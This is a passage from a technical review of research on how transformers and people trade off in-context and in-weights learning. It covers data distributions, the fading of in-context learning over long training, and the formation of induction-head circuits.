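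To measure this for each learner, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield rescaled both accuracies so that chance is 0 and perfect performance is 1, and multiplied them:

$$D = \frac{m_{\mathrm{IC}} - 0.1}{0.9} \times \frac{m_{\mathrm{IW}} - 0.1}{0.9}$$

The product is zero if either score is at chance. People averaged 0.27 on the mixed distribution, compared with −0.02 at exponent 0 and 0.08 at exponent 2.

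### Where people and transformers differed

The order of the training examples affected the two kinds of learner differently. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield split the mixed distribution into its halves and presented one after the other. Transformers learned whichever solution suited the first half and lost it while learning the other, so the index D ended near zero in both orders. People who saw the varied pictures first kept the rule while they memorized the repeated ones. They did better on the in-context test than people who saw the repeated pictures first, and equally well on the in-weights test. (The methods section labels the two orders the other way round, but the results, the main figure and the discussion agree on this direction.)

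The evidence for this human advantage is moderate. With 50 people per group, the difference in in-context accuracy had a corrected p-value of 0.019, but the difference in D had a Bayes factor of 0.97, which is evidence for neither an effect nor its absence. Two further groups saw the halves in alternating blocks, and neither differed significantly from the group that saw variety first. So the experiment shows that people do worse when they start with repetition than when they start with variety, but it doesn't show that starting with variety is better than mixing the two.

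A last experiment compared how people and transformers find the answer. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield blurred the display and let people uncover a small part of it with the mouse. On new pictures, people trained on equal frequencies uncovered the copy of the query in 84.5% of trials and the correct digit in 82.8%, compared with 43.0% and 32.6% for people trained at exponent 2. The first group searched for the matching picture first and then moved on three steps, so they connected only that picture to its digit. The transformers used an induction head, which attaches every picture in the ring to its digit before looking for the match. People and transformers are thus similar in how they respond to the data and in the broad steps of their solution, but Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield caution against inferring that they run the same algorithm.

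### Is the match with language a coincidence?

Chan and colleagues found both in-context and in-weights learning at a Zipf exponent of roughly 1, which is also the approximate exponent of natural languages. They call this match intriguing in their text and a coincidence in a figure caption.

There is a mathematical reason to expect a changeover near this value. Above exponent 1, the most common classes keep at least a fixed share of the data however many rare classes there are. At exponent 2, for example, the first class always has at least 61%. Below exponent 1, the share of any fixed group of top classes shrinks towards zero as the number of classes grows. At exponent 1, the data are spread almost evenly over ranks 1 to 10, 11 to 100, 101 to 1,000 and so on. A learner that needs both frequent repetition and a substantial share of data from rare classes is likely to find them near this exponent.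 This would also explain why the changeover came at about the same exponent for people after 150 trials and for transformers after 640,000 sequences.

These results do not yet explain language models. The 2022 experiment compared widely spaced exponents, so it can't show that 1 is better than 0.8 or 1.3. The exponent of language is also approximate, and *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* treats 1 as an idealization from which real texts deviate. Networks trained on the mixed distribution acquired both abilities without Zipf's law, and in the ring task they did so far more reliably than networks trained at exponent 1. Singh and colleagues make a weaker suggestion that fits the evidence better, which is that the skewed word frequencies of language, together with its large vocabulary, delay the loss of ICL. This may be why nobody had documented such a loss in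 large language models by 2023.

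## Long training runs in which in-context learning fades

The 2022 experiments ended after 500,000 steps, when in-context accuracy in the most bursty condition showed no sign of falling. In 2023 Singh and colleagues repeated this training with every sequence bursty and let most runs continue for up to 50 million steps. In-context accuracy peaked later than step 500,000 and then declined. They called this rise and fall transience.

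### Three curves

The standard network in these runs had 12 layers and trained on 1,600 equally common characters with 20 drawings each. Its in-context accuracy rose to a peak and then fell over millions of steps, while its in-weights accuracy slowly rose. The training loss kept falling throughout the decline, so someone watching only the loss would have missed it. Singh and colleagues therefore recommend testing in-context learning throughout training and stopping early if it starts to decline.

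In-context learning had already declined in some of the 2022 runs, but only when part of the training data was non-bursty. That decline is easy to explain, because copying doesn't help on non-bursty sequences. But when every sequence is bursty, perfect copying would bring the loss to zero, so there seemed to be no reason for training to replace it with another solution.

Repeated sequences can't be the reason either. The task allows more than 10^27 different training sequences, and a run of 50 million steps with 32 sequences each uses only 1.6 billion. (The paper's appendix gives 640 million, which is a multiplication error.) But the individual drawings do recur. There are only 32,000, so each one is the query about 50,000 times in a full run, and the network has many chances to store its label.

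The loss could keep falling even after accuracy on training sequences had reached 100%, because it depends on the probability the network assigns to the right answer. At a probability of 0.99 the loss is about 0.01, and at 0.9999 it is about 0.0001. Gradient descent therefore continues to favour whichever solution assigns the right answer a higher probability, long after both solutions answer correctly.

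The standard in-context test leaves the stored label out of the scoring, so a falling score suggests that the network is losing its ability to use the context as well as its tendency to do so. The tendency seems to weaken first. In shorter runs with ready-made image vectors and 12,800 classes, the flip score began falling before the standard score visibly declined.

### Depth, width and the size of the dataset

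Singh and colleagues described each in-context curve by how high it peaked, when it peaked and how steeply it declined. They then varied the network and the data.

| Change | Peak height | Peak time | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| More layers | no clear trend | no clear trend | about the same |
| Wider residual stream | higher | no effect reported | gentler |
| More classes | higher | no effect reported | gentler |
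| 10, 15, then 20 drawings per class | higher | no effect reported | steeper |
| 160 drawings per class instead of 20 | lower | no effect reported | steeper |

Adding layers did not help. The 18-layer network had a lower peak than the 12-layer one, but with two random seeds per condition, this difference could be chance. The two seeds never differed qualitatively, which is reasonable evidence for the fading itself but much weaker evidence for the ranking of similar curves.

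In-context learning declined more slowly as the number of classes increased, but it still declined with 12,800 classes. A moderately skewed class distribution had a similar effect, as described in the previous section.

The 2022 experiments had found that variation within a class promotes in-context learning. Consistent with this, adding drawings per class raised the peak of in-context learning, up to 20 drawings, but it also made the later decline steeper.

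Singh and colleagues compared adding classes with adding drawings per class, while keeping the total at 256,000 drawings. One dataset had 12,800 classes of 20 drawings, and the other had 1,600 classes of 160. In-context learning peaked higher and declined more gradually on the dataset with more classes. They suggest this is because each class appears less often. Over 50 million steps, each class would be the query about 125,000 times in the first dataset and about a million times in the second.

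The datasets may differ in more than frequency, though. Both presumably used the eight rotated and mirrored versions of each character, but the first gave each version its own label, while the second gave all eight the same label. With the second dataset, the network may have to match an upright character to a sideways or mirrored one in its context. That would make copying harder, which could by itself lower the peak and speed up the decline.

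### Vectors from a language model

Handwritten characters are very different from language, so Singh and colleagues replaced the drawings with token embeddings (input vectors) from Meta's LLaMA language models. After removing single bytes and characters from non-English languages, they grouped the remaining 29,612 tokens by similarity. They then took 3,200 classes of five tokens each from these groups. One class contained the tokens for "Britain", "England", "Madrid", "Spanish" and "Espagne".

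They did this twice for each of four sizes of LLaMA, which gave eight datasets. In-context learning faded in all eight. It peaked lower and earlier than on Omniglot, and declined faster. The datasets were smaller, with 16,000 item-label pairs instead of 32,000, so a lower peak and a steeper decline would be expected. The vectors were also fixed from the start, whereas on Omniglot the network had to learn to process images at the same time, which may explain part of the difference in speed.

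In-context learning was also harder to obtain. It never appeared with one initialization of the network, and it appeared only mildly with 1,600 classes of ten tokens. The experiment shows that fading doesn't depend on images, but it is only weak evidence about training on text, because each input was still eight item-label pairs and a query, and the tokens never formed a sentence.

### Weight decay

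Weight decay, or L2 regularization, penalizes large weights. Singh and colleagues added the sum of the squared weights to the loss, multiplied by a constant λ:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_i w_i^2$$

With λ at zero, in-context accuracy faded as before. As λ increased, it declined more slowly, and eventually not at all within the period tested. In some of these runs, in-weights accuracy rose slightly and then fell again. Above λ = 0.0001, in-context accuracy faded again, but in-weights accuracy stayed at zero, so the penalty was apparently too strong for the network to learn either solution well.

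They conclude that copying needs smaller weights than memorizing. This is plausible, since memorizing requires a separate pairing for each character. But the evidence is indirect, because it comes from the effect of weight decay and not from comparing the size of the weights in the two solutions. Weight decay also doesn't produce a network with both abilities, since the runs that kept in-context learning had little or no in-weights learning.

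In grokking, a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later finds a general rule that also works on new ones. Transience runs in the opposite direction, because the network starts with copying, which works on unseen characters, and later relies on stored pairings, which don't. Weight decay is thought to encourage grokking, and here it also helped preserve the more general solution. The order varies by task, however. *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* reports that networks learning to fit sine curves show in-weights learning first and in-context learning later.

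Singh and colleagues then applied weight decay to one part of the network at a time. In-context learning faded less when they applied it to the MLP blocks or to the image encoder, but it still faded when they applied it only to the attention layers. They interpret this as a sign that in-context learning lasts when in-weights learning is harder to develop, because earlier research had located stored facts mainly in MLP blocks.

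Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, found a different role for weight decay. They trained a single attention layer followed by an MLP block on random vectors, each with one of two labels. In-context learning faded only if weight decay was stronger on the attention weights than on the MLP. In their simplified model, attention and the MLP contribute separately to the output. Once the MLP has memorized the labels, attention lowers the loss so little that weight decay shrinks its contribution, which would otherwise remain, towards zero.

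Two of the 2023 results fit this account. In-context learning faded when weight decay applied only to attention, and faded less when it applied to the MLP blocks. But in the main 2023 result, in-context learning faded without any weight decay, so Nguyen and Reddy's mechanism can produce fading but can't be the only cause. They call the 2023 observations puzzling and suggest that in larger networks one overall penalty affects several circuits in ways that are hard to separate.

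### Competition for space

Singh and colleagues propose that the circuits for copying and memorizing compete for room in the residual stream, which had only 64 numbers per position. In-context learning lasted longer with a wider stream, as expected if the circuits do compete.

The researchers infer that in-context learning lasted longer in wide networks because the two circuits interfered less, not because width itself improves in-context learning. They trained networks of different widths on sequences that only copying could solve, and others on sequences that only memorizing could solve. Extra width consistently improved memorizing but not copying.

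This is suggestive, but other explanations are possible. The copying-only sequences contained just two labels, 0 and 1, which may be too easy a task to reveal a benefit of width. Widening the stream also enlarges the attention heads if their number stays at eight, and larger heads might match drawings more precisely. The experiments with decay on separate parts are also inconclusive. They support some kind of competition between the solutions, but the results would look the same if the stream had plenty of room and the solutions competed over which one reduces the loss.

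The explanation also can't depend on MLP blocks. In their 2025 work on strategy coopetition, Singh and colleagues reproduced the fading in a two-layer, attention-only network using ready-made image vectors. Different random initializations changed the timing but not the overall course. The network ended with a hybrid solution, which a later section examines, so in-context learning can give way to something other than pure memorization.

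### Imprecise matching

Competition explains why one solution might lose, but not why in-context learning is the one that loses. Singh and colleagues suggest the reason is that attention can't match precisely enough. No attention weight is exactly zero, so a head that attends to the matching label also takes in a little of every other label.

A calculation shows how much. Suppose a head attends only to the eight labels in the context, three of which are correct, and gives each correct one a raw score that is higher by g. The share of attention that goes to the five wrong labels is

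$$\frac{5}{5 + 3e^{g}}$$

This is 18% for g = 2, 1.1% for g = 5 and 0.06% for g = 8, and it never reaches zero. Because people draw the same character differently, g varies from one sequence to the next, and a few poor matches can dominate the average loss. A stored pairing avoids the matching step, since it connects the query to a label that never varies. Both solutions can reach 100% accuracy while the stored one still has a slightly lower loss, and over millions of steps that small difference could determine which solution the model ends up using.

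In 2023 this was an untested conjecture. Singh and colleagues tested a version of it in 2025 by making the relevant drawing in the context identical to the query. Each class still had 20 drawings, so only matching became easier. In-context learning then persisted in the two-layer network. They made the same change in the 12-layer setup from 2023, where the three relevant drawings became copies of the query. In-context learning again showed no sign of declining. However, even without the change, it had not completely faded by the end of the 12-layer comparison run.

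This is the best evidence that the quality of the match matters, and it agrees with the result of Bratulić and colleagues that in-context accuracy holds up better with exact copies. But it shifts the emphasis of the original idea, because attention is just as soft when the drawings are identical. Copying seems to be at a disadvantage because it has to match a query to drawings that vary, with softness as one reason why a poor match hurts accuracy.

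Neither explanation covers every known case. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that in-context learning fades on a task called Balls and Urns in a one-layer transformer that never learns induction heads. An account based only on how induction heads match and copy is therefore incomplete.

### Runs in which in-context learning survived

Other groups have reproduced the basic pattern. Kapl and colleagues saw a gradual decline in all four of their network designs. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) reports fading on a different artificial classification task. The main contrary evidence comes from Bryan Chan and colleagues, whose 2024 theory of choosing between predictors is discussed in the previous section. They trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer for millions of steps on contexts that always contained the query's class.

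They ran two such experiments. On artificial vectors, in-context learning did not fade at all, which they describe as contradicting the 2023 finding. On Omniglot, it weakened after a few million steps but never disappeared completely. Their in-context test shifts the training labels by one place and counts the stored label as wrong. It therefore resembles the flip test and is stricter than the standard one, so a lenient test doesn't explain these results.

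| | Singh and colleagues, 2023 | Bryan Chan and colleagues, vectors | Bryan Chan and colleagues, Omniglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Pairs in the context | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Classes | 1,600, equally common | 5 common, 5 rare | 20 common, 1,603 rare |
| Training sequences | practically never repeated | 10 million, reused | 10 million, reused |
| In-context learning | faded | persisted | declined in part |

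The experiment with vectors differs most in the length of its context. The context has only one pair, and its label is always right, so the network can copy the label without comparing the query to anything. The vectors also had no noise, so a network that did compare them would find an exact match. If copying fades because matching is imprecise, it should persist here. The result is therefore compatible with the 2023 runs, but it shows that in-context learning doesn't always fade in transformers that could solve a task either way.

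Bryan Chan and colleagues offer a similar explanation. They expect the outcome to depend on how difficult each solution is. In the Omniglot experiment, half of the context was irrelevant, so the network had to pick the right pair. They could not confirm that copying was the worse solution there. Training a network only on sequences with a relevant context could measure how well copying works, but that network may memorize instead of copying.

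For the Omniglot result, how often the model was trained on each character may matter as much. The 20 common characters made up 90% of the queries, so each rare character appeared in only about one query in 16,000. That is a tenth as often as in the standard 2023 runs and slightly less often than with 12,800 equally common classes, where the decline was also slow. If the remaining in-context learning was mainly on the rare characters, as in the other Omniglot runs, a partial decline after a few million steps could be an early stage of a complete one.

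Those other runs also show that how fast in-context learning fades doesn't depend only on how rare the characters are. When a tenth of the contexts were irrelevant, in-context learning on the rare characters appeared and then faded in every run shown, and a rare character had been the query only about 200 times after 100,000 steps. When the contexts were always relevant, some in-context learning lasted for millions of steps, probably because storing labels in the weights then helps the network so little.

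The remaining differences are harder to assess. Depth had no consistent effect in the 2023 experiments, but they didn't isolate the effect of having a single attention head. Reusing 10 million sequences could also change how easily a network memorizes. Bryan Chan and colleagues don't report how many seeds they used for the two long experiments, so it is unclear how much the outcome varies. An Omniglot run with their small network, equally common characters and 50 million steps would help separate these possibilities.

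The decline can also reverse, so longer training may not settle every case. When Singh and colleagues added MLP blocks to their two-layer network in 2025 and trained it on 12,800 classes with five drawings each, in-context learning faded and later came back. They concluded that it was hard to say how such networks would eventually behave, and limited their main analysis to networks without MLP blocks.

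## Circuit studies: how in-context learning forms

Test scores show when in-context learning appears and fades, but not which circuits form in the network along the way. To study these circuits, several researchers have trained transformers with only two attention layers, which are small enough to examine part by part. They mainly wanted to know why in-context accuracy often stays flat for a long stretch of training and then jumps, as Olsson and colleagues had also seen in language models.

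### The induction circuit on five tokens

The sequence A 24, B 25, A ? has five positions, and the table shows what an induction circuit adds to the residual stream at each one.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (query) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | A | 24 | B | 25 | A |
| After the first layer | A | 24, preceded by A | B, preceded by 24 | 25, preceded by B | A, preceded by 25 |
| After the second layer | – | – | – | – | the same, plus a copy of 24 |

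The first-layer head copies each token into the next position, and the second-layer head uses these copies to find the label 24. *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (Reddy, 2024) describes these steps in more detail. The first head uses only positional information, so it works the same way whatever the tokens are. It writes its copy of A into a "buffer", a set of directions at right angles to those that hold the label.

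The buffer has to be separate because the second head finds position 2 by matching the query to the buffer, but copies only the label. If A and 24 shared directions, the head would copy a mixture of the two. The query would also match position 1, which contains A itself.

The second head therefore has to learn which directions to read for each purpose. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) treated this as a separate step, called routing, and found that it matters in practice. They gave a new network the first layer of a trained one. The new network's second layer learned much faster if both networks had started from the same random weights, because the directions the first layer uses depend on those starting weights.

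### Reddy's network and data

Reddy's network has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a three-layer MLP that chooses the label. Instead of drawings, it receives random vectors. Each class k has a fixed centre μ_k, and each item is

$$x = \frac{\mu_k + \varepsilon\eta}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}}$$

where η is fresh random noise and ε sets how much the members of a class differ. The context contains eight item-label pairs. There are only 32 labels, so with 1,024 classes about 32 classes share each label. Reddy could also adjust the number of classes, the Zipf exponent, P(bursty) and the number of times the query's class appears in the context.

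This small setup reproduced the main effects of the 2022 experiments. More classes, more repetition in the context and more variation within a class all raised in-context accuracy and lowered in-weights accuracy. At a Zipf exponent of 1, the network both learned in context and stored the labels of the most common classes. These effects therefore don't require a deep network, an image encoder or MLP blocks between the attention layers.

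If any of the training sequences were non-bursty, Reddy's network always ended with the in-weights solution, whereas Chan and colleagues had found strong in-context learning at P(bursty) = 0.9 in 2022. Reddy expected this, since copying alone can't bring the loss to zero on non-bursty sequences. The two results may differ only because Chan and colleagues measured accuracy at a fixed point in training, before their network had settled.

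In-context learning did not fade in Reddy's simulations when every sequence was bursty. He suggests that the much larger networks studied in 2023, which were trained on a finite set of drawings, may slowly memorize their data. His own network received new noise with every item, so it never saw the same item twice unless the noise level ε was zero.

Reddy also tested whether one network had the capacity for both solutions. He mixed in sequences that paired new classes with randomly chosen labels, so that the network could reach zero loss only by learning both to copy and to recall. It learned both, so with 256 classes and no noise, limited capacity can't be why networks usually settle on one solution. Reddy suggests that the two solutions race, and whichever brings the loss close to zero first leaves little error for the other to correct.

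### Before and after the jump

To follow the induction head during training, Reddy tracked four quantities, averaged over 1,000 test sequences:

- the first-layer attention from each token to the one before it
- the second-layer attention from the query to the correct label
- the second-layer attention from the query to all the labels in the context together
- the probability that the network outputs some label from the context, right or wrong

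The last two rose first. During this slow phase, the network learned to pick one of the eight labels in the context at random, which raised its accuracy from 1 in 32 to about 1 in 8. First-layer attention was still spread evenly over all earlier tokens. Then both parts of the induction head appeared together, exactly when accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The order was the same for all six random seeds.

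The order alone doesn't show that the slow phase causes the jump. Reddy therefore replaced the attention layers with a reduced model with three adjustable numbers. These set how strongly labels attend to the preceding item, how strongly the query matches the buffers, and how strongly the query attends to labels in general. When he fixed the general attention to labels at zero, the jump still occurred. The two remaining numbers and the classifier were enough to reproduce all the effects of the data.

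Removing the benefit of guessing among the context's labels had a larger effect. Reddy used eight labels in total and put all eight in every context, so limiting guesses to the context's labels gave no advantage. Only two of six runs found the in-context solution, while the others moved slowly towards a worse one. The full network showed the same pattern, learning reliably in context only when there were more labels than the context could hold. Learning to guess from the context's labels therefore seems to help the induction head form, although some runs succeed without it.

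### Why accuracy stays flat and then jumps

Reddy explains the jump with a formula for the loss. Let a be the strength of the first head's attention to the previous token, b the strength of the second head's matching, and c how well the classifier turns a copied label into the right output. With N pairs in the context and L possible labels, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \ln\left(1 + (N-1)e^{-z} + (L-N)e^{-z'}\right)$$

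$$z = c\,\frac{e^{y}-1}{e^{y}+2N}, \qquad z' = c\,\frac{e^{y}}{e^{y}+2N}, \qquad y = b\,\frac{e^{a}}{e^{a}+N}$$

Here z is the correct label's lead over the other labels in the context, and z′ is its lead over labels not in the context. Of the three strengths, a acts only through b, and both act only through c. Evaluating the formula at N = 8 and L = 32 shows the effect of this dependence.

| Previous-token attention (a) | Matching (b) | Copying (c) | Probability of the correct label |
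|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3% |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3% |
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 11% |
| 3 | 0 | 50 | 11% |
| 0 | 3 | 50 | 27% |
| 3 | 3 | 50 | over 99.9% |

Even a perfect previous-token head (a) doesn't help without matching (b), and neither helps unless the classifier can use the label they retrieve (c). Gradient descent changes a weight only if a small change would lower the loss. When all three strengths are zero at the start, small changes to a or b have no effect. Only c can improve, because a stronger c lets the network rule out the 24 labels absent from the context. This is the slow phase, and it ends with accuracy near 1 in 8 because increasing c doesn't help the network choose among the eight labels in the context.

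As c grows, however, small improvements in matching start to lower the loss, so b grows. That makes previous-token attention useful, so a grows too. Each increase makes the others more useful, and since y is in an exponent, accuracy rises very steeply. When L equals N, even c has no effect at the start, so the loss surface is flat in all three directions, which explains why several runs got stuck.

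The formula leaves out the randomness of training batches and the noise that other tokens add to the vectors. The slow phase it predicts may also be absent in some language models. Many language models use the same vectors to represent input tokens and to score output tokens, and Reddy notes that this could make c large from the start.

### Holding parts of the network fixed

Two quantities can rise together during training without one causing the other, so Singh and colleagues tested causes directly in 2024 with a method they call clamping. Throughout training, they replaced the output of one part of the network with what a perfect version of that part would produce, and let gradient descent train the rest. If the plateau disappeared, the lack of a working version of that part had been causing it.

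The network had two attention layers with eight heads each and no MLP blocks. Each sequence contained two labelled drawings and a query. The labels were drawn at random from a set of five for every sequence, so the study concerns how in-context learning forms and not how it competes with in-weights learning.

Without clamping, accuracy levelled off at 50%, because the network gave equal probability to the two labels in the context. Accuracy then rose to 99.99%, and the network also did well on new characters and on pairs of labels that had never appeared together in training.

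For the clamping experiments, Singh and colleagues used a single second-layer head. They supplied a perfect first layer, for example, by giving this head a shifted copy of the sequence to match against. For A 0 B 1 A, the shifted copy is A A 0 B A, which puts each item in the position of its label. To supply perfect copying, they converted the head's attention scores for the labels directly into the network's output.

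| Clamped | Left to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | everything | plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| Previous-token attention | everything else | much the same |
| Whole first layer | matching and copying | plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 |
| Copying | first layer and matching | short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 |
| First layer and copying | matching | nearly smooth |
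| First layer and matching | copying | smooth, with no plateau |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the network needs three sub-circuits. The first layer attends to the previous token and copies it forward, the second head matches the query to that copy, and the network carries the label through to the output. Each sub-circuit is learned smoothly when the other two are already perfect. The plateau appears only when at least two must develop together. Earlier researchers had focused on how the network finds the right label and treated copying it as easy.

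A simplified version of their toy model shows how three smooth processes can produce a plateau. Suppose the network succeeds to the extent that the product of three strengths, a, b and c, reaches 1:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2$$

Gradient descent then increases a at the rate (1 − abc) × bc. If all three strengths start at 0.1, this rate is only about 0.01. Clamping c at 1 raises it to about 0.1, and clamping both b and c raises it to 0.9. With nothing clamped, progress is slow until the strengths have grown enough to speed up one another's growth. If b and c are clamped, a grows quickly at first and slows steadily as it approaches its target, so there is no plateau.

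This is very close to Reddy's explanation. Singh and colleagues describe their three sub-circuits as different from his, but both accounts involve a previous-token step, a matching step and a copying step whose effects multiply. Clamping adds causal evidence that the steps slow one another's learning. It also showed that copying is learned smoothly on its own, which ordinary tracking had missed. When the researchers made attention to the correct label perfect in saved versions of a normally trained network, the loss still fell abruptly. The smooth learning appeared only when they clamped from the start of training.

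### Which data delay which part

Singh and colleagues then changed the data to see which part slowed down. Adding classes delayed matching but not copying, probably because the network had to tell more characters apart, while adding labels delayed only copying. Each change delayed the jump as a whole.

This is compatible with the 2022 finding that more classes promote in-context learning. The labels in the 2022 experiments were fixed, so the network could also memorize them. More classes can slow down both copying and memorization and still favour copying, provided they slow memorization more. The clamping study isolates the slowdown in copying, which the earlier experiments couldn't separate from the larger slowdown in memorization.

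### Several heads doing the same job

Even this small network had a more complicated circuit than the simplest, two-head version. All eight second-layer heads behaved to some degree like induction heads. The strongest reached 98% accuracy alone, but the other seven together did about as well. Removing one head at a time would therefore have suggested that hardly any of them mattered. Networks with only one second-layer head also learned the task, but later, so the extra heads seem to speed up learning.

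Three first-layer heads attended to the previous token, and each supported at least one of the strongest induction heads. The other five helped with copying. When Singh and colleagues removed the output of these five but kept the second layer's attention unchanged, accuracy fell to 34%. The same test on the three previous-token heads left accuracy at 99.85%. The first layer therefore helps produce the label that reaches the output, a role that the simple diagram of the circuit leaves out. Larger models probably depart further from the diagram. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that the mechanism becomes more complex with more layers and MLP blocks but still works by matching and retrieving.

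### Learning confined to 28 directions

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* derives mathematically how an induction head and a store of memorized pairs affect each other's growth, which neither 2024 study does. The derivation is for a network with two attention layers, one head per layer and about 50,000 trainable weights. Each sequence contains four pairs of symbols and a query. The 16 common symbols form fixed pairs that the network can memorize. The 64 rare symbols, which make up 90% of the data, receive new vectors for every sequence, so the network can't memorize anything about them.

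The proof relies on symmetry. If swapping one common pair for another leaves the training data equally likely, the average gradient must be the same for both pairs. A weight matrix can then learn only two links for each symbol, one to itself and one to its usual partner. A similar argument shows that it can learn only two links for each position, one to itself and one to the position before it.

The weights can move in 28 directions, one for each combination of options. The first head has these four options. The second head also has four, but each side of its comparison can use either the original vector or what the first head retrieved, which makes 16. The output layer has two options for each of four kinds of stored information, which makes eight. A network that starts within this 28-dimensional subspace stays in it throughout training.

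In the experiment, only four of the 28 directions grew appreciably. Three of them form the induction head and correspond to the same steps that the 2024 studies identified: attending to the previous symbol, matching, and copying the retrieved symbol to the output. The fourth provides in-weights learning by mapping a symbol straight to its memorized partner. Tests that kept only chosen directions in the trained network confirmed these roles.

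| Directions kept | In-context accuracy | In-weights accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 77% | 22% |
| The four main directions | 76% | 14% |
| The three in-context directions | 75% | 10% |
| The in-weights direction | 1% | 99% |

Removing any one of the three in-context directions reduced in-context accuracy to 5% or less. The network scored only 22% on the in-weights test while its induction head was active, even though it had stored the common pairs almost perfectly, so a low in-weights score doesn't necessarily mean that the pairs weren't stored. The context in this test doesn't contain the answer, so the head presumably retrieves a wrong symbol that outweighs the right one.

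### How memorized pairs slow the induction head

In-weights learning came first in this experiment. It needs only one direction, so it doesn't have to wait for other parts to develop. Once the network has memorized the common pairs, it already answers those queries correctly, and they no longer help to train the induction head. If f_r is the share of rare symbols and f_v is how often a common symbol appears with something other than its usual partner, the gradient for the in-context directions shrinks to

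$$\left(f_r + (1-f_r)f_v\right) \times \text{its value without memorized pairs}$$

With 10% rare symbols and partners that never vary, the induction head keeps only 10% of its gradient. If common symbols have an unusual partner 20% of the time, it keeps 28%. This explains why rare classes and changing labels favoured in-context learning in the earlier experiments. The formula is exact only in the limit of a large vocabulary and very strong memorization. In the main experiment, where 90% of symbols were rare, the induction head keeps at least 90% of its gradient, so memorization should have slowed the induction head's learning very little.

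A second result is that burstiness increases the in-context gradient, which is about b times as large when the relevant pair appears b times in a long context. The result assumes that irrelevant pairs far outnumber the repeats, which isn't true of the Omniglot task, where three of the eight pairs come from the query's class.

Long contexts without repeats instead delay the formation of induction heads. An earlier paper from the same group, *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found that the time until an induction head appears grows with the square of the context length. Reddy's formula also implies a longer delay, since extra tokens dilute attention in both layers.

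### What the simplifications cost

The symmetry argument makes memorization look easier than it usually is. Because the common pairs are interchangeable, all the pairs the network memorizes count as one direction, and here there were only eight. On Omniglot, where a network may have to memorize 1,600 labels, in-context learning came first. The finding that in-weights learning comes first is therefore specific to tasks with a few very common pairs.

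The proof also assumes that each head writes its output in fixed directions that don't overlap with those of other heads, which removes the routing problem that Singh and colleagues found to matter. The paper only sketches an extension to networks that learn where to write. It proves that training stays inside the subspace, but has only experimental evidence that a network with ordinary random weights moves towards it. The main experiment used one random seed and 250 training steps.

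The results for a three-layer version suggest that a single seed may not be enough. Three different induction heads are possible in that network, one for each pair of layers, and the starting weights determined which one formed. Strengthening part of one circuit sometimes helped another form instead, so the outcome was hard to predict even in a network this small.

This setup also can't explain why in-context learning fades. Rare symbols get new vectors in every sequence, so the network can never memorize them and copying never becomes redundant. In the Omniglot runs, every character kept its label for millions of steps, long enough for the network to replace the induction circuit with another mechanism.

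## Circuit studies: what replaces in-context learning

The in-context and in-weights tests did not fully show how the 2023 networks answered once in-context learning had faded. In their 2025 work on strategy coopetition, Singh and colleagues studied a small network in which in-context learning also fades. They found that it ended with a hybrid of in-context and in-weights learning, which they named context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL). In CIWL, the weights determine which label belongs to the query, but the network can output that label only if it appears in the context.

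### Four tests for three solutions

The network had two attention layers with eight heads each, no MLP blocks, and a 64-dimensional residual stream. It trained on 12,800 Omniglot classes with 20 drawings each, and every class kept the same label throughout. Each sequence contained two item-label pairs and a query. One of the pairs always came from the query's class, so the correct label was always in the context.

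Suppose again that A has label 24, B has 25, C has 7 and D has 311. A training sequence might be "A 24, B 25, A ?". CIWL uses the stored link between A and 24 to find the label 24 in the context and copies it. Singh and colleagues used four tests to tell these solutions apart.

| Test | Example | ICL | CIWL | Pure IWL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context | A 0, B 1, A ? | 0, correct | guess | guess |
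| CIWL | C 24, D 311, A ? | guess | 24, correct | 24, correct |
| In-weights | C 7, D 311, A ? | wrong | wrong | 24, correct |
| Flip | A 25, B 24, A ? | 25, scored as correct | 24, scored as wrong | 24, scored as wrong |

In the CIWL test, the right label is present but attached to the wrong character. The other three tests work as described earlier. Every test except the in-weights one is scored on only the two labels in the context, so guessing is right 50% of the time.

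A network with pure in-weights learning would also pass the CIWL test, so the evidence for the hybrid is a high score on that test together with a score near chance on the in-weights test.

### Almost no pure in-weights learning

The network ended with this combination. Its score on the flip test rose above 50% early in training and later fell to about zero, while its score on the CIWL test reached 98.7%. At 32 sequences per step, both solutions were present from about step 94,000 to step 625,000, so the change came much sooner than in the 12-layer networks.

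Singh and colleagues continued the run for 16 times as long to see whether pure in-weights learning would eventually appear. At the end, accuracy on the in-weights test was only 0.08%, which is ten times the chance level of 0.008% but still close to zero.

They traced the small excess to the direct path from the input vectors to the output scores, which bypasses attention. With every attention head removed, the network still ranked the correct label above a random other label 62% of the time. That is better than chance, but it implies that on average about 4,800 of the 12,799 other labels scored higher than the correct one. Removing the direct path and keeping the heads lowered accuracy on the CIWL test by only two percentage points, to 96.7%.

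The hybrid is easier to learn than pure memorization, probably because the context reduces the choice to two labels. The stored information only has to distinguish the right label from one alternative, while a network using pure in-weights learning has to pick the right label from all 12,800.

### How the hybrid finds and copies a label

By the end of training, all eight second-layer heads attended from the query to the label that training had paired with it, whichever character that label was next to. On average they gave it about 80% of their attention. To check that the heads also copied what they attended to, Singh and colleagues kept one head active at a time and set its attention by hand. The more of the head's attention they assigned to the correct label, the more often the network output that label.

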